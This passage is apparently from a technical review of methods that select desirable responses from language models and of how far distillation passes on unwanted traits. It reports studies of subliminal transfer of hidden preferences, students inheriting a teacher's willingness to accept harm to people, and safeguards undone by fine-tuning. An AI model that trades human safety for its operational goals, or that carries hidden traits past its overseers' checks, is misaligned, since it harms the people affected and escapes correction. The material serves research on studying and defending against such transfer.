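*Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply* (Towle and Zhou, 2023) introduced SimSR, which finds 15 candidate replies and simulates 25 replies that the user might want to send. It then picks the three candidates that together have the best expected match with the simulated replies. On Reddit, SimSR scored 2.40 on a measure of word overlap with the real reply, compared with 2.04 for taking the three top-ranked candidates. A system with a continuous latent variable scored 2.12, and on a second dataset it did slightly worse than taking the top three.

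Towle and Zhou (2023) use one idea from PASA in *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems*. They built sets of replies as training data using a modified SimSR that had access to the recorded reply during its search, and they cite the PASA paper for the benefit of this kind of hint. They then trained a second model on the finished sets. This is close to distillation, but with hard targets and no discrete latent variable.

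Their later work moved further from the original proposal. In *Enhancing AI Assisted Writing with One-Shot Implicit Negative Feedback*, Towle and Zhou (2024) used the fact that a user had ignored every suggested reply to guide what a writing assistant produced next. Towle has since worked on applying one-to-many techniques to computer vision, for example in *SeqSAM* (2025), a system that generates several plausible outlines of a structure in a medical image.

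### Generating a range and then choosing

A separate group, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), kept the idea of learning the range of valid responses and then choosing among them, but used neither a latent variable nor a student model. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* calls latent-variable methods largely impractical for modern language models because of the models' size. That seems too strong, since Fleuret's 8-billion-parameter model needed only about 3% more computation.

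Their system has a language model write five different replies, showing it the earlier ones each time. A second model, trained on people's preferences, then picks one. With Llama 2 13B, human judges preferred the chosen reply to the model's ordinary reply by 50% to 17%, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to a random choice from the same five by 51% to 25%, so the benefit came from the selection as well as from the wider range.

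## Other ways to select the desirable responses from a learned distribution

PASA's student learns which actions are desirable from walkthroughs, so the method needs written examples of good responses. Many developers instead score responses with an automatic test, a rule or a reward model trained on people's preferences. These can score any response a model produces, so this approach works with one ordinary model and doesn't need a latent variable or a teacher.

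### Best of N

The simplest method doesn't change the model at all. The model generates N responses to each context, and the scorer picks the best one, much as PLATO chose among its 20 candidates. If the wanted response has probability p and the samples are independent, at least one of them is the wanted response with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At the furnace, each sample has a 10% chance of being the winning move, so the chance of getting the winning move at least once is 57% with eight samples and 97% with 32.

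The model has to generate all 32 samples every time it responds, whereas PASA uses extra compute only in training. The number of samples needed also depends on how rare the desirable response is. For a 99% chance of getting it at least once, the model needs 44 samples if the response has a probability of 10%, but about 4,600 if its probability is 0.1%.

If the scorer is wrong, extra samples make a bad choice more likely. Suppose it mistakenly gives "eat coal" the top score. A player who takes the first command sampled eats the coal 15% of the time, while a player who takes the highest-scoring command eats it 73% of the time with eight samples and 99.4% with 32.

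### Filtered fine-tuning

A developer can avoid this repeated cost by training the model on its own best responses. The loop has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each context.
2. Score them and discard those below a threshold.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy.
4. Repeat with the new model, if necessary.

With a perfect filter, only "put coal in furnace" survives, and one round is enough in principle. Suppose instead that the filter always keeps the winning move but also lets through one in ten of the other actions. Each round then multiplies the odds of the winning move by ten, and its probability rises from 10% to 53%, then 92%, then 99%.

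If the developer also accepts "examine furnace", a perfect filter gives that command 75% and the winning move 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this filtered distribution is the ideal result of selection, because it removes every wrong answer and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model.

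Small samples can spoil this result. With eight samples per context, 43% of contexts like the furnace produce no winning move and drop out of the training data, which then over-represents the contexts the model already handled well. Amin and colleagues proved that a stricter threshold, which keeps only the top few responses from a large pool, can eliminate whole kinds of valid response.

### Rewards with a KL penalty

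Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model and adjusts it to raise their average reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference. With p for the reference, q for the new model and r for the reward, the objective for one context is

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best q, divide by β and write r(x)/β as log exp(r(x)/β). The two terms then combine:

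J(q)/β = −Σ q(x) log [q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all responses, so that q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z is a proper distribution. Then

J(q)/β = log Z − KL(q‖q*).

Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so the optimum is q*, the original distribution p(x|c) multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls it the "reward-tilted reference".

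The table applies this formula to the furnace, with a reward of 1 for the winning move and 0 for everything else.

| Action | Reference | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| west | 45% | 27% | 7% | 0.02% |
| examine furnace | 30% | 18% | 5% | 0.01% |
| eat coal | 15% | 9% | 2% | 0.007% |
| put coal in furnace | 10% | 45% | 86% | 99.96% |

The tilt can make the rarest action the most likely one, which a change of temperature cannot do. The imperfect filter can do this too. A round of filtering that multiplies the odds by ten has the same effect as a reward of 1 at β = 0.43, and a second round is equivalent to halving β.

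The unwanted actions stay in the same proportions to one another, so "eat coal" is still half as common as "examine furnace". A developer who objects to "eat coal" in particular could give it a reward of −1, which at β = 0.25 lowers its probability from 2.4% to 0.04%.

### Labels for good and bad text

Control-token training keeps the bad responses in the data and labels them. The developer uses a classifier or a rule to judge each piece of text, then puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trains on all of the text in the ordinary way. When people use the model, the developer adds the "good" marker to the context.

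By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the labelled data perfectly gives

p(x|c, good) = p(x|c) p(good|c,x) / p(good|c).

If the labels at the furnace are always right, the model asked for "good" always puts the coal in the furnace. If 5% of the labels are wrong in each direction, it puts the coal there 68% of the time and eats it 5% of the time.

This is similar to Towle and Zhou's approach of learning the whole range of responses before choosing among them, but it needs only one model. The marker acts as a latent variable whose value is already known, so training needs no recognition network and no KL penalty that could cause posterior collapse.

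Korbak and colleagues tested the idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), adding the markers from the start of pre-training instead of during fine-tuning. They aimed to reduce toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code, and cut unwanted output by up to about a factor of ten. Google later put toxicity markers on a small part of the pre-training data for PaLM 2.

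### Distillation into a limited student

When a student model is too small to copy its teacher, the result of distillation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Minimising the forward KL makes the student cover all of the teacher's modes, along with some responses the teacher never gives, while minimising the reverse KL makes it concentrate on the most common mode. Minka's example with two linked variables shows the same effect.

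MiniLLM, a distillation method from 2023, used the reverse KL so that a small language model would concentrate on its teacher's most common responses. Those may not be the desirable ones, so the developer still needs a reward or a curated dataset to select responses, and the reverse KL can then sharpen the selection. For a student that can learn only one action at the furnace, the reverse KL is 0.80 with "west" and 2.30 with "put coal in furnace", so it learns "west". If the developer first tilts the teacher with a reward at β = 0.25, the values become 2.65 and 0.15, and the student learns "put coal in furnace", which is the winning move.

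*f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared four measures of the distance between teacher and student. Two of them, the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, treat teacher and student symmetrically. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of both. The table shows the results for dialogue, where the teacher was DialoGPT. Likelihood risk is lower when the student's text is more probable, and coverage risk is lower when the student covers more of the teacher's range.

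| Distance minimised | BLEU-2 | Likelihood risk | Coverage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 3.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Reverse KL | 4.01 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.83 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Total variation | 4.73 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The forward KL gave the best coverage and the least probable text, as the theory predicts. It also had better coverage than the reverse KL on the other three tasks, but the reverse KL's text was only slightly more probable on two of them and no more probable on the third. The symmetric measures came closest to the teacher's BLEU-2 score of 5.03, while a student trained without a teacher scored 3.56.

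*AMiD* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the balance by comparing the teacher or the student with a mixture of the two. The type of mixture affects how many of the teacher's modes a limited student keeps. If the teacher gives the winning move a 10% probability and the student gives it zero, an equal arithmetic mixture gives it 5%, but a geometric mixture gives it zero. Shin and colleagues also proved that a student flexible enough to match the teacher exactly would do so with any of these mixtures, so the method can't select anything by itself.

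PASA's soft targets use cross-entropy, so they push the student to cover everything the teacher covers. Its hard targets instead push the student towards the walkthrough move.

### Responses the model never gives

None of these methods can select a response to which the model assigns zero probability. Best-of-N never samples it, so a filter can't select it. The reward tilt multiplies its probability by exp(r/β), which still gives zero. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a control token also leaves the probability at zero. A student trained to copy its teacher has no example of the response to learn from.

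*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the penalty is the forward KL(p‖q) instead, the optimum can include high-reward responses that the reference never gives. But in practice, the new model would have to try such a response before a reward could reinforce it.

A language model gives every string some probability, so the practical limit is the number of samples. If the winning move had a probability of one in a million, a reward of 1 at β = 0.05 would in theory raise it to 99.8%, but the model would need about a million samples, on average, to find the move once. Top-p sampling can also reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, as it does for the winning move at the furnace, and then no number of samples will produce it.

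PASA isn't subject to this limit in the same way, because the walkthroughs supply the winning move even if the teacher gives it almost no probability. This is an advantage of PASA, but it weakens the argument for learning the whole range of responses first. Selection methods that choose from the model's own samples depend most on a broad first model.

### How similar are the outputs of current models?

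In the furnace example, the developer doesn't mind if the model stops taking three of the four actions. But a request for a poem has many good answers, and a model that has learned to maximise a reward might give only a few of them.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts). In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

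A similarity above 0.8 is far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired responses, partly because those random pairs usually answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by pairing some of the original responses that answer the same request but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. This leaves an effect to explain, but a much smaller one than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

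The two groups also disagree about how to describe the metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in a two-dimensional plot, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label them. They found a river in 80.5%, weaving in only 13.6%, and many rarer images. However, most of the rarer images came from responses that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 responses with only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

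That is concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither group has a sample of human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without such a sample, we can't tell whether models' responses are less varied than people's or whether models just use the cliché as often as people do.

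Neither study isolates the effect of rewards. Jiang and colleagues list pre-training data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes but do not determine which are responsible.

### The loss at each stage of training

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how each training stage affected the diversity of responses from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage. They asked each copy to continue poems and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between its responses. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 20.8%, and preference training then reduced it to 10.8%. The preference stage used DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and has the same theoretical optimum as reward training with a KL penalty.

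In this model, supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity in absolute terms than the later preference training, which removed nearly half of what remained. Some of the loss from supervised fine-tuning is probably useful, because a base model may produce off-task responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently tend to narrow a model's outputs. Depending on the model and the dataset, the outputs can be too varied or too uniform, and fine-tuning can correct either.

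The narrowing can be severe. When Jang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases its logit was over 14 nats above those of the alternatives, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would only reduce those odds to about 1,100 to one, so a best-of-32 search would almost never sample a second option.

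### People prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the people who rate responses. Familiar text is easier to read, and raters may prefer it even when it is no better. They model the reward as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p(x),

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, p(x) is its probability under a base model, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, so correctness couldn't explain a preference for one over the other. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of this may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since usefulness depends on more than correctness.

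Putting this reward into the tilt formula gives

q*(x) ∝ p(x)^γ exp(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several responses are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on p(x)^γ, as they would when sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, which makes "west" even more common at the furnace and the winning move even rarer.

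The bias can also outweigh a real difference in reward. If the winning move has a true reward of 1 and β = 0.25, an unbiased scorer raises its probability to 86%. With α = 0.57, the winning move reaches only 23%, and "west" gets 59%. The size of this effect is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from ratings and average log-probabilities per token, which have a different scale. But a reward from human raters can bring back the preference for common responses that selection was supposed to overcome.

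Reward models may add errors. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward model scores matched the human ratings less well when the responses were of similar quality. Part of that decline is unavoidable, since correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrower. Still, if a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses, training will favour one of them arbitrarily.

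### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that outputs can collapse even with unbiased rewards and perfect training. Under the optimum derived above, the ratio between two responses is

q*(x₁)/q*(x₂) = p(x₁)/p(x₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

A small difference in reward can therefore have an enormous effect. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by about 10^43. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same optimum as a guarantee against collapse, since every response that the reference can give keeps some probability. The guarantee is correct, but a response with a probability of 10^−43 will almost never be sampled.

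When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference. So if the developer rewards "examine furnace" and "put coal in furnace" equally, no value of β will change the three-to-one ratio between them. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a flaw in the objective because a rare correct answer never becomes as likely as a common one, whereas Kruszewski and colleagues think the same property makes the target a good one.

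*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a common complaint about reward training on mathematics and code, that models become more likely to succeed in one attempt but often less likely to succeed at least once in many. The equal-reward case can't explain this. If correct answers get 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt raises the total probability of a correct answer on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. At the optimum, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would therefore rise for every k. If it falls, training hasn't reached this optimum, or the developer has left out the KL penalty.

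Kruszewski and colleagues saw the pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checked proofs. After training with GRPO, a standard method, and no KL penalty, the model did much better than the original on the first attempt, but the original overtook it by the sixteenth attempt. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof all 16 times. With a strong KL penalty, only three of the 200 test problems went from solvable to unsolved, but fewer problems became easy.

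They blame the reverse KL, which reward training implicitly minimises and which favours a few modes when the model can't match the target exactly. Their alternative interpolates between the forward and reverse KL. A setting near the forward KL had the highest success rate in 256 attempts of all the methods they tried, and a setting near the reverse KL roughly matched ordinary reward training on the first attempt. They say they don't know whether the choice of divergence matters because of the model's limits or the path training takes.

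One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments also suggests that the path of training affects the result. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". In theory, the two answers should have kept their original ratio. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the one the original model preferred. Once an answer stops appearing in the samples, its reward has no effect, and a weak KL penalty does little to bring it back.

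*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting the collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, also raises the reward for rare good responses. For each response above a quality threshold, the new reward is

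r(z) + β [log p(z) − log p(x)],

where z is the good response that the reference gives most often. In the furnace example with two acceptable actions and β = 0.25, "put coal in furnace" gets a bonus of 0.27, and both actions end up at 49%. On creative requests, a small chatbot trained with one version of MARA gave an average of 4.62 different kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 after GRPO. The untrained model gave 4.01, so on this measure GRPO itself had caused no clear loss.

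A stronger KL penalty is the simpler option, but how well it works depends on the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared it with replay, which keeps training the model on different kinds of correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, where the original model was already varied, the model trained with a penalty of β = 0.3 had a diversity score of 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. The model trained with replay scored 0.557 and solved 79.7%. On the MathIR task, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 20.7% of problems, compared with 81.6% for the one trained with replay.

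### Asking for several responses at once

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to produce others. In "verbalized sampling", Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several responses in one prompt, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They argue this works because reward training has narrowed the range of answers the model gives to "tell me a joke", but the typical answer to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

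On creative writing, this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary prompt. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with the method and less than a quarter without it. When asked to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet reported probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

Verbalized sampling may increase diversity more by asking for a list of responses than by asking for their probabilities. In one study, people rated how different the two jokes in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems, for which the plain list scored 2.07 and verbalized sampling scored 2.39.

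Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simpler change, rewording the request, for instance by telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. Every rewording they tried increased the spread of the embeddings. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

These results suggest that reward training often makes responses rare without erasing them. A developer can then ask the model to list responses and use a scorer to choose among them, as Lee and colleagues did for dialogue. If a model at the furnace can list all four valid actions, the scorer can find the winning move in that one list instead of in 32 separate samples.

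## Whether the undesirable behaviour is left behind

The fourth premise is that distillation can pass on only the desirable part of what a teacher has learned. For a student at the furnace, that could mean any of three things:

- The student seldom types "eat coal".
- Nobody can easily get it to type "eat coal", for example by rewording the prompt or fine-tuning it a little more.
- It never acquired a tendency to eat coal.

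A student can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hinton and colleagues distilled a student without showing it any 3s. It answered "3" too rarely at first, but once they corrected a single bias, it recognised nearly all 3s. The low number of "3" answers would have misled a developer who wanted a student that couldn't recognise 3s.

PASA shows at most that the student seldom picks a bad action. The student trains on ordinary players' moves before it learns from the teacher, so it has already seen bad ones. Towle and Zhou didn't try to elicit bad actions afterwards, and their score counts a harmless detour the same as a fatal mistake.

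The walkthroughs define what is desirable, so robbing a house counts as desirable if a game's winning route involves it. Evidence about whether students inherit *harmful* behaviour has to come from other experiments.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass a trait to a student through data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

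1. They instructed a teacher to be obsessed with an animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded any response that contained anything else, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked this student 50 questions along the lines of "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

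The original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained only a small adapter, using a technique called LoRA. Wolf preference peaked with a medium-sized adapter, and subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standard text placed before each question. Removing that text at test time reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so Nief and colleagues go too far in concluding that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and of the training context.

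A short calculation shows why numbers could carry a preference at all. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning to love wolves has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this move with the teacher's own is

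Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly towards it, even if every input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues' results fit this account, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says the transfer works only when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must share starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what teacher and student had in common. In the table, a control is a student trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

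| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary for transfer, but they make a very large difference. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so the risk in practice may be lower than these results suggest.

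The results differed in another experiment, where the students wrote ordinary text and learned from soft targets, the teacher's probabilities for each next token. All the students acquired some of the preference, and the transfer wasn't consistently stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Screening the text for the animal didn't prevent this, because the teacher's probabilities still included the animal's name. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, the transfer dropped sharply, though not to zero when teacher and student were the same model.

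PASA also uses soft targets, and its teacher has nearly the same design as its student. The student could therefore pick up undesirable behaviour from the teacher, and nothing in the method prevents this.

### Correct answers from a teacher that accepts harm

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a harmful trait in a setting much closer to ordinary practice than distilling a fondness for wolves from lists of numbers. They used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one to avoid it. They then tested both on ManagerBench, where a model has to choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Training did not significantly change either version's scores on general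 tests or its willingness to carry out harmful requests.

All the teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 on science and technology. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct responses. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. No student shared a base model with its teacher. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm after training.

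| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. Tang and Yen selected responses for correctness, which is a sensible rule, but the students still picked up the teacher's attitude to harm. PASA's walkthroughs are a similar rule, since they select winning moves regardless of any other property.

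A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same order, but the effects were weaker and less regular with a second family of teachers, built from a Mistral model. The students also showed no consistent change in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

Reading the training data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, where the two teachers would continue the same text differently. These made up about 2% of the tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "hold". Leaving them out of the training loss cut the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce the gap, and having another model paraphrase the responses didn't eliminate it.

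Whether later safety training helped depended on the kind. Preference training with DPO raised harm avoidance in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher from 28.1% to 65.5%. The student of the original teacher reached 72.5% after the same training, so a gap of seven points remained. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made harm avoidance worse, leaving every student it was tried on below 8%.

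Earlier evidence was harder to interpret. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on responses that two teacher models gave to 52,000 neutral prompts. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six student-teacher combinations. But in two of the six, the model was trained on its own responses, so at least one model became more toxic without learning from another model. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their earlier safety training. Tang and Yen's comparison of opposed teachers avoids this problem, because forgetting should affect both groups of students alike.

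Shimabucoro and colleagues also showed that selection can change a property that the developer measures. They generated several responses to each prompt and trained on the least toxic one, which reduced toxicity by up to 40%.

### Starting the student from scratch

The best support for the fourth premise is *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone.

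Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, so a test of ordinary behaviour would have shown no difference between them. But when both were fine-tuned on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that started from the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

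PASA's student resembles the bilingual one because it learned from mixed-quality play before distillation. Towle and Zhou can therefore claim only that their student seldom makes bad moves. To claim more, they would at least have to skip the first of their four training stages.

A developer doesn't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues took a model with both capabilities, suppressed the unwanted one with standard unlearning methods, and distilled the result into a fresh student. Unlearning alone was easy to reverse. The distilled students resisted reversal much better, and sometimes came close to a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the worst teacher still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3% for a better one, and the worst teacher's student was less resistant.

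Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights θ instead of discarding them:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage gave more resistance but needed more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute. The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a ready-made model from which they tried to remove hazardous knowledge. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

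This can be reconciled with the experiments on subliminal learning and imprinting, which seem to contradict it. Korean is a large body of information that can't be reconstructed from a teacher's English, while a preference for wolves is a small adjustment to a model that already has the concept of a wolf. Tang and Yen's students likewise already had the concept of harm, and training only had to change how they weighed it. The distinction isn't absolute, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions studies in which some capabilities and hidden triggers also passed to students. Lee and colleagues also measured how quickly students relearned a skill, which wouldn't reveal a small change in attitude.

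### Toxic data that made toxicity easier to remove

Even if robust removal takes this much work, Towle and Zhou's approach implies that a developer might do better to include undesirable data from the start than to leave it out. The results of Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, imply the same. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the total.

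They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text, to push it away from toxic output. An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary text shows how much each method damaged the model.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
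|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic under every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and its loss rose much less. Steering became less effective once the share of 4chan text passed 10%.

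Li and colleagues argue that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixed up with unrelated features, so suppressing it also disturbs those features. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activations, and these were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on the most 4chan text than for the model trained only on clean text.

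These results measure how often the model is toxic while steering is on. The 4chan model has clearly learned the behaviour, and anyone who has its weights can turn steering off and get the more toxic model back. Li and colleagues also tested prompts designed to force harmful output. With strong steering, these succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but the difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be chance. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the toxicity back.

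### Filtering that made knowledge hard to recover

Filtering has a long-known drawback. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, based on 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, reports that filtering lowers the risk of toxic output but also lowers performance on standard tests. Later work on filtering out hazardous knowledge is more encouraging.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of knowledge about biological threats, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas existing safeguards usually fail within a few hundred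 steps.

Even harmless fine-tuning can undo a safeguard added after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but models pre-trained on filtered data still lacked the harmful knowledge.

However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, even though they had never acquired the knowledge in training. Circuit breaking blocked this, so it complements filtering, although no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

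Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

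After refusal training, the model with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. This suggests that Li and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to every kind of undesirable data. If it did, these models should be hard to train to refuse medical questions, because they learned very little about medicine. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, though, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

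### Knowledge and tendencies

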